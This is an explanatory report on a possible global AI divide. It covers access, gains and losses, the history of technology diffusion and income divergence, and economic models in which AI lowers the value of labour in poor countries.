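# How Advanced AI Could Divide the World's Populations, and Which Countries Are Most Exposed

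## What a global AI divide would be

A global artificial intelligence (AI) divide would split the world's people into the AI-advantaged, whose incomes and services AI markedly improves, and the AI-excluded, who miss those gains or lose income because of AI. Development economists discuss it mainly as a split between countries. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, control the most advanced AI systems and the chips and data centres behind them. Many poorer countries export goods and services produced by low-wage factory and office workers, whose labour AI could make less valuable. But AI could also help poor countries that are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, because it can supply part of what such people know at very little cost.

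### Access, gains and losses

People use the word "divide" for three different situations. The first is a gap in access, where some people can use AI and others cannot because they lack electricity, a phone, a connection or a tool that works in their language. The second is a gap in gains, where AI raises incomes or improves schools and clinics much more for some people than for others. The third is loss, where AI cuts an income that somebody already has. Access is the easiest to measure, since researchers can ask people whether they use AI. Gains and losses are harder, because measuring them requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

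People can have access to AI and still lose from it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) illustrates its chapter on jobs with Perlah, a call-centre worker in the Philippines who answers calls from customers of an American bank. She works in business process outsourcing (call-centre, back-office and similar work for clients who are often in another country), which employs about 1.3 million Filipinos. An AI tool listens to her calls and suggests replies, some of them useful. She wonders how long customers will keep preferring a human voice. A survey of AI use would count Perlah as a user even if she were about to lose her job.

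A country could end up worse off from AI even if most of its workers use it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 1,000 workers, 600 use a chatbot and each gains the equivalent of $50 a year from it, or $30,000 in total. Another 20 of the 1,000 answer calls for foreign clients at $5,000 a year. The clients replace ten of them with AI, and those ten find local work at $1,500, losing $35,000 a year between them. The country is therefore $5,000 a year poorer, while the savings on wages go to the clients and their AI suppliers abroad. If each user gained $60 instead of $50, the country would be $1,000 a year better off, but its access statistics would be the same.

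People can also benefit from AI without ever using a chatbot. The World Bank reports that in the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. In Kenya, small business owners had equal access to an AI adviser on their phones, but only those whose businesses were already doing well profited from it.

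*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a UN Development Programme (UNDP) publication, makes a similar distinction between a "capability gap" and a "vulnerability gap". Countries on the wrong side of the capability gap miss out on AI's benefits because they lack the necessary digital infrastructure or adopt AI only piecemeal. The vulnerability gap concerns harm: job losses with no public money to cushion them, welfare systems that overlook people missing from the data, and dependence on foreign software that the government cannot audit. The distinction is useful, but the capability gap combines access to AI with gains from it, and the Kenyan case is a reason to treat these separately.

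Economists call the narrowing of income gaps between countries convergence and their widening divergence. Unequal gains from AI do not by themselves cause divergence. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI adds more to growth in rich countries than in poor ones, but total output still grows faster in the poor ones. Poor countries would keep catching up, but more slowly than they would without AI.

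### Between countries and within them

Inequality between countries compares averages, usually income per person. Inequality within a country compares its residents with one another. Some measures of world inequality split exactly into these two parts. One is the Theil index, which equals zero when everyone has the same income:

T = Σ sᵢ ln(yᵢ / ȳ) + Σ sᵢTᵢ

Here sᵢ is country i's share of world income, yᵢ is its average income per person, ȳ is the world average, and Tᵢ is the same index calculated among the country's residents. The sum with the logarithm measures inequality between countries, and the other sum measures inequality within them. AI could push the two in opposite directions. If it made India's software firms far more productive and did nothing for its villages, India's average income would rise towards the world average, reducing inequality between countries but increasing inequality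 among Indians.

So the line between the AI-advantaged and the AI-excluded need not follow a border. Consider a software engineer in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, and a farm worker in Bihar, a poor and largely rural state. The engineer has a laptop, good English and work that AI speeds up, but may still lose out. The World Bank cites research which found that the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, code or images, reduced monthly job postings in India for the white-collar occupations most open to AI use and least helped by it, and that the drop fell disproportionately on entry-level workers. An experienced engineer may gain from the same tools that leave a new graduate without a first job. The farm worker has little to fear from a chatbot but may also have little to gain. The savings in Telangana went to smallholders, who decide what to plant and when. A labourer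 without land benefits only if the farmer hires more workers or raises their pay.

There is also a divide between women and men within countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article based on the agency's report of the same name, reports that about 4.7% of women's jobs in a recent sample were highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Smartphone ownership in South Asia is up to 40% lower among women than among men, according to the same article. A woman there can easily be more at risk than a man of losing from AI and less able to use it.

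This report focuses on countries partly because the gaps between them are already so large. Within Asia and the Pacific alone, incomes in Singapore are nearly two hundred times those in Afghanistan, according to UNDP. Another reason is that governments redistribute money mostly inside their own borders. If an American bank replaces call-centre staff in Ohio with AI, the United States can tax the extra profit and support the people who lost their jobs. If those staff are in Manila, the Philippines has the unemployed workers but cannot tax most of the profit. Schellekens names the Philippines and Viet Nam as countries that face such job losses without the public funds that rich countries can spend on retraining.

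### Exposure, adoption and preparedness

Exposure is the share of jobs or tasks that AI could in principle do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it for them, so it is not a forecast. Exposed work may be automated, meaning AI does a task in place of a person, or augmented, meaning AI helps a person do it. Perlah's tool augments her work, whereas a voice agent that took the calls itself would automate it. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Low exposure protects people from loss but also leaves less work for AI to improve.

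Adoption means actual use by people, firms or governments, and its depth varies widely. A shopkeeper who translates a message with a chatbot has adopted AI, and so has a bank that uses it to run whole workflows.

Whether adoption does much good depends on a country's preparedness, meaning its infrastructure, skills, institutions and rules for using AI productively. The International Monetary Fund publishes an index of preparedness, which UNDP relies on heavily. The World Bank prefers the term "complements" for the things AI needs in order to work, some of which are very basic. In 2024, by the World Bank's figures, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, so an AI tutor that teaches by written message would not be much use to them.

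AI may also change how income is divided between workers and owners. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land. If AI lets a firm produce the same output with half the staff, output per worker doubles, but the firm's wage bill may well shrink. The World Bank cites evidence of a similar pattern in the European Union, where the labour share tends to fall in regions with more AI patenting. The effect is worse for a poor country if the owners live abroad, because their share of the gain then leaves the country.

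Most of the statistics use the World Bank's four income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). The Bank revises the list each July using gross national income per person, which includes what residents earn from abroad. From July 2026, according to the Indian exam-coaching site Shankar IAS Parliament (2026), the low-income group ends at $1,175 a year, the lower-middle at $4,635 and the upper-middle at $14,375. "Developing countries" usually means all countries below the high-income group, which together have about 6.8 billion people.

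The income groups are useful but crude. A country can move up a group without becoming better off. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised income per head on paper. Jordan moved up after its statisticians revised their estimate of the economy's size upward by nearly 10%. Studies of "lower-middle-income countries" may also cover different places depending on when they were written. The Philippines, Viet Nam and Sri Lanka became upper-middle-income countries in 2026, so older studies count them in the lower-middle group.

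### Two rival expectations

In December 2025 UNDP warned that AI could begin a new period of rising inequality between countries. Its report takes its title from the "Great Divergence", the split in world incomes that followed the Industrial Revolution. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) names Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics as the principal author. UNDP argues that countries with good connectivity, skills, computing power and regulation will take up AI sooner and earn more from it, while countries without them will adopt it slowly and be less able to absorb the damage, from lost jobs to rising demand for energy and water. For much of the past half-century many poorer countries had been catching up in health, education and income, and UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI may erode that progress. The warning is about AI that governments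 leave unmanaged, and UNDP insists that divergence is not inevitable. Schellekens says that, by default, AI may narrow the gaps between countries in places, but the forces that widen them will probably dominate.

The World Bank (2026) took a very different view in August 2026, announcing that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments act quickly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It argues that training enough doctors, agronomists and capable officials takes generations, while AI adapted to local languages can give anyone with a basic phone access to some of their expertise. In the Bank's view, poor countries do not need to build giant models for this, because small, cheap tools will do for most purposes. They also have fewer office jobs to lose. In his foreword to the Bank's report, chief economist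 Indermit Gill applies the decade-for-a-century claim to medical, legal, educational and agricultural services for people who now go without them, and does not forecast a century's worth of income growth in ten years.

The two institutions largely agree. They list nearly the same conditions, and the World Bank itself warned that AI could widen gaps between and within countries if governments fail to act. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a similarly conditional position in July 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) reports that the panel does not expect countries to share the benefits fairly without investment in infrastructure, people and governance.

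The Bank and UNDP differ partly in what they compare poor countries with. Gill uses those countries' own recent past, writing that even on the worst-case estimates developing economies would grow faster than they did in the early 2020s. UNDP compares them with rich countries. Both could turn out to be right, since a farmer in Telangana could be better off than before and also further behind an office worker in Singapore. But the Bank's claim would be in doubt if clinics and schools did not improve even where power, connections and training had arrived, and UNDP's would be if badly prepared countries kept catching up anyway.

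### What the evidence can establish

Nobody can yet run that test directly. The World Bank concedes that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth, creates more and better jobs or improves services at scale. Researchers therefore use different kinds of partial evidence for different parts of the question.

Historical evidence can show how long earlier technologies took to reach poor countries and what happened to income gaps in the meantime, but it doesn't establish that AI will follow the same course. Confident analogies have a poor record. For example, Schellekens recalls that Thomas Edison expected motion pictures to make books obsolete.

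Economists use models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance that machines become a cheap substitute for most human work. Models are useful for showing that a fear is coherent, or that it depends on a premise nobody had noticed, but they cannot show that the premise is true. Scenarios about AI far more capable than today's have the same limit. Population models are more reliable in one respect, because everyone who will be twenty in 2045 has already been born, but they do not show how many employers will want those people's labour.

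Exposure indexes rate tasks, so they can identify which workers AI might affect, but not whether anyone will adopt it or whether it will help those workers or replace them. Growth projections rely on assumptions about adoption and productivity instead. Schellekens observes that economists' estimates agree on the direction of AI's effect on growth but differ greatly on its size.

Usage data measure access to AI but not whether it raises incomes, and even the picture of access depends on which figure is used. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that nearly 70% of AI users live in developing countries, but that in many low-income countries only about 5% of people use it.

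Employment and export data come closest to showing losses as they happen, but it is hard to tell whether AI caused them. Firms also stop hiring when interest rates rise or a boom ends, so researchers compare how occupations more and less exposed to AI changed after it arrived. These data also miss most workers in poor countries. UNDP estimates that 88% of jobs in India are informal, and a farm worker in Bihar does not appear in a database of online vacancies.

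Field experiments are much better at showing cause and effect. Researchers give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare the results, which can establish what the tool did for the people who received it. Researchers learn much less about how the tool affected everyone else. If a shopkeeper with an AI adviser takes customers from the shop next door, the trial may record a gain even though the town as a whole is no better off.

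Comparisons of whole countries combine these strands and can show which countries rely heavily on work exposed to AI and are poorly prepared for it. They provide only weak evidence that AI caused what followed, because countries differ in many other ways.

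## The historical record of technology and income gaps

The large income gaps between today's countries mostly developed over the past two centuries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses the historian Angus Maddison's estimates to compare average income in "Western" countries (most of western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan) with the average elsewhere. The Western average was 1.9 times as high in 1820 and 7.2 times as high by 2000. The World Bank illustrates this Great Divergence with Britain, which was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

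Incomes diverged because some countries began to grow steadily much earlier than others. Western Europe's income per person grew by about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1800, a rate that doubles income in roughly 350 years. At the 2% a year that became normal in industrial countries, income doubles in 35 years. A country that started growing two generations later than another could therefore end up with a quarter of the other's income per person, even if its own income never fell.

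### Catching up since 1990

Around the 1990s, poorer countries began on average to grow faster than richer ones. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) calls this convergence "unconditional" because poor countries catch up on average even without adjustment for differences in schooling, investment or policy. The *World Inequality Report 2022* finds that the ratio of average incomes between the richest tenth of countries and the poorest half fell from about 50 to a little under 40 in two decades. But the pace was slow. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) estimates that gaps closed by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, a rate that would leave half of a gap remaining after a century.

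Economists disagree about how broad this catching-up was. In *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* (2020), Johnson and Papageorgiou reviewed fifty years of growth and concluded that developing countries as a group had not closed the gap with advanced economies. The result depends on the period studied and on whether countries are weighted by population. China's rise is only one success among more than a hundred cases if each country counts equally, but it transforms the result if each person does, because China had over a billion poor people in 1990. China's average income is now around the world average, so its growth will no longer reduce inequality between countries as it used to.

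The catching-up has probably also weakened. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that World Bank economists concluded the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the Iran war have hit the poorest countries especially hard, leaving them with heavy debts and weak investment. The Bank has called the 2020s a "lost decade" for growth in lower-income countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. AI is therefore arriving after a period of slow, uneven convergence that may be over.

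### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Most major technologies eventually reached nearly every country, yet incomes diverged. To explain why, Comin and Mestieri distinguish between the adoption lag and the intensity of use. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology after it arrives, compared with Western countries and after allowing for the size of its economy. For example, a country with one telephone exchange in its capital has adopted the telephone, but its intensity of use is low because most of its people still cannot make a call.

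They estimated both from the way use grows over time. In simplified form, the curve for one technology in one country is:

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The terms b and c are the same for every country, and a mainly reflects intensity. A late arrival shifts the curve right, and low intensity shifts it down. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still flattening sharply means the technology arrived recently.

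Comin and Mestieri's data cover 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. About two thirds of the country-technology pairs gave estimates precise and plausible enough to use. Across those pairs, the average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. The gap varied by technology. The average country used cars, which depend on roads, fuel and mechanics, only about 27% as intensively as the West.

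Over two centuries, non-Western countries narrowed the gap with Western countries in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere, while one invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years. A similar trend line puts non-Western use at 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and at about 24% for one from 1983. That decline is only a rough guide, because the year of invention explains just 11% of the variation in how intensively non-Western countries used a technology.

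When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth, technology diffusion alone multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so they attribute 75% of the divergence to diffusion, down from 80% in an earlier working paper. The late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them explains the divergence in the twentieth.

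The 75% is an accounting result, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Bad roads, scarce credit or interest groups that block a new technology could each limit its use, and some of these also lower incomes in other ways. The result therefore does not show that shipping more machines to poor countries would have closed three quarters of the gap.

In a prominent comparison, the World Bank reports that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The Bank takes the historical lags partly from Comin and Mestieri, so its figures do not independently confirm their findings. The Bank also seems to measure something slightly different, since it describes the lags as the time from first use in rich countries to wide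 adoption in poorer ones. More importantly, ChatGPT's fast arrival is weak evidence on whether AI will narrow income gaps, because lags had already shrunk greatly by the late twentieth century, when differences in use were driving incomes apart.

More recent data offer some hope that intensity of use can converge too. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They again found that developing countries used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies, except for mobile networks launched since 1990. They estimated that developing countries' use was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Many poor countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile.

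This exception is weaker than it looks because the network data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For mobile phones and the internet, developing countries are at less than 45% of the advanced-economy level, according to the same study. The 2G estimate also rests on 23 countries out of 110 with data. Fink and colleagues note that digital technology and incomes converged at the same time, but do not claim that one caused the other.

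### The development ladder

The countries that caught up fastest did so by using imported technology intensively, usually in factories. Economists call their route a development ladder, which runs from farming to simple export manufacturing and then to more complex goods and services. South Korea is the standard example. In the early 1960s it was poor and most of its workers were farmers. Its first successful manufactured exports included plywood, wigs and clothes, which took many workers but little schooling to make. A farm worker who moved to a sewing line produced much more value than before, even if the factory never improved.

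Exports mattered because few Koreans could afford to buy what the factories made. Foreign sales also earned the dollars that firms needed for imported machinery. In the 1970s the government directed cheap loans to steel, ships and chemicals, and Hyundai began building oil tankers to designs from a Scottish yard. By the 1980s Korean firms were exporting cars and making memory chips. As wages rose with each of these steps, the simplest work became unprofitable in Korea, which gave poorer countries a chance to take it up. In 1979 the Korean firm Daewoo trained about 130 workers from Desh, a new garment maker in Bangladesh. Many of them later left to start or manage other factories, and clothing became Bangladesh's main export.

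The Desh trainees learned to run and repair machines, organise a production line and work out the cost of an order. Firms that export also learn what foreign buyers will reject, how to keep quality constant over thousands of pieces and how to deliver on a fixed date. Buyers often help by supplying designs and sending inspectors. Economists call this process learning by exporting, and the knowledge helps firms make the next, more difficult product.

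It is hard to prove that firms learn by exporting, because better firms are more likely to export anyway. Clerides, Lach and Tybout, in *Is Learning by Exporting Important?* (1998), studied firms in Colombia, Mexico and Morocco and found that this mostly explained why exporters performed better. Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman avoided the problem in *Exporting and Firm Performance* (2017) by offering export orders to randomly chosen rug makers in Egypt. Profits at those firms rose by 16 to 26% compared with the others, and their rugs became markedly better. The experiment is strong evidence that exporters learn, although results from small rug workshops may not apply to heavy industries such as shipbuilding.

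### Fewer factory jobs for later arrivals

Even before generative AI, it was becoming harder for poor countries to grow richer through manufacturing. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2015) studied 42 rich and developing countries from around 1950 to 2012. Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises as a country develops, then falls as people move into services. Rodrik found that the share now peaks at a lower level, and at lower incomes, than it did in the countries that industrialized first. That share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy at incomes of around $14,000 per person in 1990 prices. In India and many African countries, it seems to have peaked at about $700.

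Rodrik also found that, after controlling for income, population and each country's fixed characteristics, manufacturing's share of employment was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. A larger dataset of up to 87 countries showed a drop of 6.5 points since the 1970s. Latin America did worst, while Asia and strong exporters of manufactures elsewhere, such as Mauritius, largely escaped the decline. In a separate group of 40 mostly European countries, low-skilled workers bore almost all of the decline between 1995 and 2009.

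It may seem odd that poor countries lost factory jobs when their own factories were not especially advanced. Rodrik's explanation is that they are too small to influence world prices. In his model of such a country, manufacturing's share of employment rises only if this sum is positive:

p + m − n

Here p is the growth rate of the world price of manufactured goods relative to other goods, m is productivity growth in the country's factories and n is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose factory productivity grows by 3% a year and other productivity by 1%, but automation and Chinese competition push the relative price of manufactures down by 3% a year. The sum is −3 + 3 − 1 = −1, so workers leave manufacturing even though productivity is growing faster there than in the rest of the economy. A poor country can therefore lose factory jobs because of automation elsewhere, even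 if it has barely adopted the technology itself.

This is serious because productivity in formal manufacturing has tended to catch up with the world's best even in badly governed countries, while productivity across whole economies has not. Services are an uncertain replacement for manufacturing. Software and finance firms can export and become more productive, but they mainly hire skilled people. Shops, barbers and street stalls hire almost anyone, but they can grow only as fast as their local customers' incomes.

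Other economists think Rodrik is too pessimistic. In *The Importance of Manufacturing in Economic Development* (2017), Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets treated developing countries as one group and found that manufacturing's share of their output and jobs had not fallen, but that manufacturing had become concentrated in a few populous countries, above all China. This is compatible with Rodrik's results and offers little reassurance to other countries. Kruse, Mensah, Sen and de Vries challenge Rodrik more directly in *A Manufacturing (Re)naissance?* (2023). Using data up to 2018, they found that manufacturing's share of employment had begun to rise again in a number of African and Asian countries.

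But more manufacturing jobs need not lead to growth like Korea's. Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik, in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2021), found that larger firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia were becoming more productive without hiring many people, while small firms hired but did not become more productive. The larger firms used far more machinery per worker than one would expect in countries where labour is so cheap. In *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations* (2024), Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz argue that manufacturing can no longer absorb the surplus labour of poor countries because modern factories need too much capital and skill, and that governments should raise productivity in the services where most people will work. Their case is persuasive for countries starting to industrialise now, though Bangladesh and Viet Nam were able to grow through manufacturing quite recently.

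### What past technologies can predict

History gives fairly good grounds to expect that AI's arrival in a country will be a poor predictor of how much the country gains. Earlier technologies required costly changes before they brought much benefit. Factories had to change their layouts to benefit from electric motors, for example, and computers did little for productivity until firms changed how they worked. Countries could prosper from technologies invented elsewhere, as South Korea did, but only if they used them heavily and well.

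AI might break this pattern in a favourable way, because it can supply some of the skills that were missing when earlier technologies arrived. Unlike a steam engine, a chatbot can teach people how to fix a pump or prepare an export order. The World Bank's optimism rests largely on this difference. It is a good reason not to assume that AI will take as long as electricity to become useful, but people will still need power lines and bank loans, which a chatbot cannot provide.

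Past technologies are a much worse guide to what happens if AI replaces labour itself. Machines have destroyed many jobs, such as hand-spinning, but people could still do things that machines could not, and employers in poor countries could hire them cheaply. Convergence in East Asia depended on that. Comin and Mestieri even build continued demand for labour into their model by fixing labour's share of pre-tax income from production at 70%, however advanced the technology becomes. Better technology then always raises wages in the long run, so the model cannot show what would happen if machines could do workers' jobs for less than workers need to live on.

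## Economic models of labour losing its value

Suppose an hour of work costs a company $30 in a rich country and $3 in a poor one, and workers in both are equally productive. Shipping and coordination add $1 if the work is done in the poor country, so the company pays $4 and saves $26. Economists call this practice of moving work to lower-wage countries labour arbitrage. Exporters in South Korea and Bangladesh grew by offering foreign buyers such savings.

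A machine that does the same work for $10 an hour undercuts workers in the rich country but not those in the poor country. It can still do the poor country some harm. Many companies have kept work at home because of regulations, customers' preferences or habit. The machine saves them $20 an hour without moving, and going abroad would save only $6 more, so fewer will bother. The machine also limits wages in the poor country, because it becomes cheaper than workers there once their pay rises above $9.

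If the machine's cost falls to $2, it undercuts workers in both countries. The poor country's workers could keep the export work only by accepting $1 an hour, a third of what they earned before. Trade could continue, since people can usually compete at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. At a cost between $3 and $4, the machine replaces workers who serve foreign customers but not those who serve local ones, because local customers don't pay the extra $1.

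Once machines are cheaper than workers in every country, wages no longer determine where companies put the work, and capital, energy and institutions matter more. For a $30,000 machine that runs 5,000 hours a year, interest comes to $0.30 an hour if the owner borrows at 5% and $0.90 an hour at 15%. If power cuts then halve its running time, the $0.90 doubles to $1.80. A country with expensive credit and unreliable electricity would therefore be a bad place to install the machine, even if its workers were cheap. Fear of expropriation or slow courts would deter companies further.

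The example has assumed equal productivity so far. If a worker in the poor country gets less done in an hour, the machine can undercut that worker at a higher price:

m = w/q + s

Here m is the cost below which a machine is cheaper than the poor country's workers, w is their hourly wage, q is their output per hour as a fraction of the rich country's, and s is the cost of shipping and coordination for the amount of work a rich-country worker does in an hour. With equal productivity, m is $4. It rises to $7 if the poor country's workers are half as productive and to $13 if they are a quarter as productive, in which case even the $10 machine is cheaper. Wages in poor countries are low partly because productivity is low, so a tenfold wage gap protects their workers less than it suggests.

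Low wages also delay the benefits of automation. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 would save $15,000. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000. The worker in Lilongwe keeps the job, but Malawi misses any growth the robot would have brought.

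### A model with a rich and a poor country

The example takes wages and the cost of machines as given. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, built a model at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which wages, investment and trade all respond to better machines. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published their 2022 version, with the same main conclusions. They call the machines "robots" but mean any technology that can replace labour, including AI software. Output in each country is:

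Y = A K^α M^(1−α)

M = [e^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, and M is the combined work of people and robots. L is the number of workers, Z the quantity of robots and b how productive each robot is. The constants α and e set how much ordinary capital and labour contribute. A is total factor productivity, meaning output beyond what the quantities of labour and capital explain. In the basic version, only A differs between the two countries. Alonso and colleagues set it so that output per person in the rich country is 15 times that in the poor one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries.

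The results depend mostly on σ, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with robots. If σ is 3, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of robots leads firms to use 3% more robots per worker. In the opening example, where the rich country's wages are ten times as high, it would use ten times as many robots per worker if σ were 1 and a thousand times as many if σ were 3. Alonso and colleagues tried values from 1 to 3. They could not estimate σ rigorously, but they found that across 43 countries in 2010, factories used about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker where wages were 1% higher.

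In the model, the AI revolution is a doubling of b in both countries. The poor country gets the new technology at the same time as the rich one, so none of the results come from a delay in access.

The first reason that incomes diverge is that robots account for a larger share of income in the rich country. Their share there is 4% at the start, compared with only about 0.04% in the poor country if σ is 3 and wages differ by ten to one. With σ at 3, a doubling of robot productivity therefore eventually raises the rich country's output per person by about 39%, and the poor country's by much less. If σ is 1, robots have the same share of income in both countries and the two gain equally, so incomes diverge for this reason only if robots are a close substitute for labour.

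Capital flows can make the poor country's output fall for a time. Better robots make investment more profitable, especially in the rich country, where they replace higher-paid workers. Savers in the poor country therefore lend abroad instead of investing at home. When σ is 3, the poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for an extended period, and its output and wages fall. Wages also fall in the rich country, but by less and for a shorter time.

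The remaining channel is the terms of trade, the price of what a country exports relative to the price of what it imports. Alonso and colleagues studied it by adding a second good and a second kind of worker to their model. Skilled workers, those with more than secondary education, make up 30% of the workforce in the rich country and 2% in the poor one. Robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive. The poor country specialises in the good that needs more unskilled work. Robots let the rich country produce that good more cheaply, so its price falls and the poor country earns less for each unit it sells.

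### Temporary and permanent losses

The losses from capital flows are temporary. As the rich country accumulates robots, the returns on them fall, and capital in the poor country recovers until output and wages are higher than before. The poor country also ends up with foreign assets that pay interest. Its government could prevent the outflow by closing the borders to capital, which in the model spares the country most of the disruption. But its people then lose almost all of the long-run rise in consumption, because they own none of the rich country's robots.

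How good that remedy looks depends on who owns the savings. Alonso and colleagues model each country as a single household that receives all wages, profits and interest. In an actual poor country, a small wealthy group would own most of the foreign assets, and a factory worker who took a pay cut during the outflow would not later receive interest from abroad.

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses a newer IMF model in which people belong to different generations. Developing economies adopt AI later than advanced ones and at first face higher costs of capital. The divergence between them is temporary but may last a long time. Within countries, income shifts from younger households that live on wages to older ones that own assets. A country may therefore catch up too late to help someone who started work during the divergence.

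The robots' share in production can also leave the poor country permanently further behind. The country is richer than before, but nothing in the model makes its wages or its use of robots catch up, because its total factor productivity remains as low as before. The terms-of-trade loss is also permanent, and if robots are a close enough substitute for unskilled workers, it leaves the poor country's output per person lower than before the robots improved. Investment cannot reverse this, because the lower price of the country's only product makes investing there less attractive.

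Alonso and colleagues say this last result depends on which workers the machines replace. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the relative price of the poor country's product would rise. They wrote in 2020, when many economists expected automation to hit unskilled work hardest. Generative AI has since proved most useful for writing, programming and other office tasks. A garment exporter might now see its terms of trade improve, while an exporter of call-centre and back-office services faces the fall in prices the model predicts for unskilled work.

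Evidence from industrial robots only partly fits the model. *Diffusion of Industrial Robots and Inclusive Growth* covers 74 economies between 2004 and 2016. Robots were associated with higher productivity and employment in developed economies but had no significant link to either in developing ones, roughly as expected if robots matter most where firms use them most. However, the spread of robots was associated with a lower labour share only in developing economies, whereas Alonso and colleagues' basic model predicts a larger fall in the rich country.

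### Technology that reduces the demand for labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model automation differently. Instead of making existing robots better, their innovation lets machines do tasks that previously required people. World output is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K now includes skills as well as machines, and automation raises α. This shrinks labour's share of income, 1 − α, but it also raises output. The effect on workers' total income, for a small increase in α, is proportional to:

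(1 − α) ln k − 1

Here k is the world's capital per worker, scaled so that the new technique just breaks even when k is 1. The logarithmic term is the gain from higher output, and the −1 is the loss from displacement.

Suppose labour's share falls from 65% to 64%. If k is 2, output rises by about 0.7% and workers' income falls by almost 1%. If k is 10, output rises by 2.3% and workers' income rises by about 0.8%. Workers break even when k is about 4.7. They are therefore worst off when an innovation is just good enough for firms to adopt but adds little to output, and a much better machine could harm them less.

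A country that owns only labour loses whenever workers do. Other countries lose if they own too little capital to share in the higher profits. With the same numbers and a k of 2, Korinek and Stiglitz's formula implies that a country is worse off if its capital per worker is below about 44% of the world average. They think some countries, such as China, have changed enough to be among the winners.

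They describe a particularly bad case, in which a densely populated country with little farmland exports simple manufactures to pay for food. If a machine makes those goods more cheaply, wages could fall below the cost of subsistence. The same reasoning applies to natural resources. If AI helped the world use much less oil, the climate would benefit but oil exporters would become poorer. Exporters of rare earth metals might fare very differently.

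These are short-run results. Automation makes capital more profitable, so its owners accumulate more of it until the return comes back down. If capital and labour are the only inputs, workers must be better off in the end, because only labour remains scarce. But if production also needs land or minerals, which nobody can accumulate, their owners may receive the whole gain and more, at workers' expense. Skilled workers could likewise gain at the expense of unskilled ones. Whether a loss of labour income is permanent depends on what else is scarce once machines are plentiful. The extreme case, in which machines can replace people in every task, belongs to scenarios about general AI.

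The models so far assume competition, which passes much of the benefit of better machines to customers. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that AI markets will be competitive. Developing a system is expensive but serving another customer costs very little, so a few firms can supply the whole world and charge well above cost. Their profits would go to owners and tax authorities in the firms' home countries. Only cross-border transfers could compensate workers in other countries who lost income, and such transfers are small and politically difficult.

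Korinek and Stiglitz think AI could reduce the demand for labour, but it could also help workers, as microscopes and thermometers did, and governments can encourage that kind of innovation. They argue that even a 10% chance of large-scale labour-saving progress would justify preparing for it. This is a sensible reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence of how likely such progress is.

### Skills and the speed of catching up

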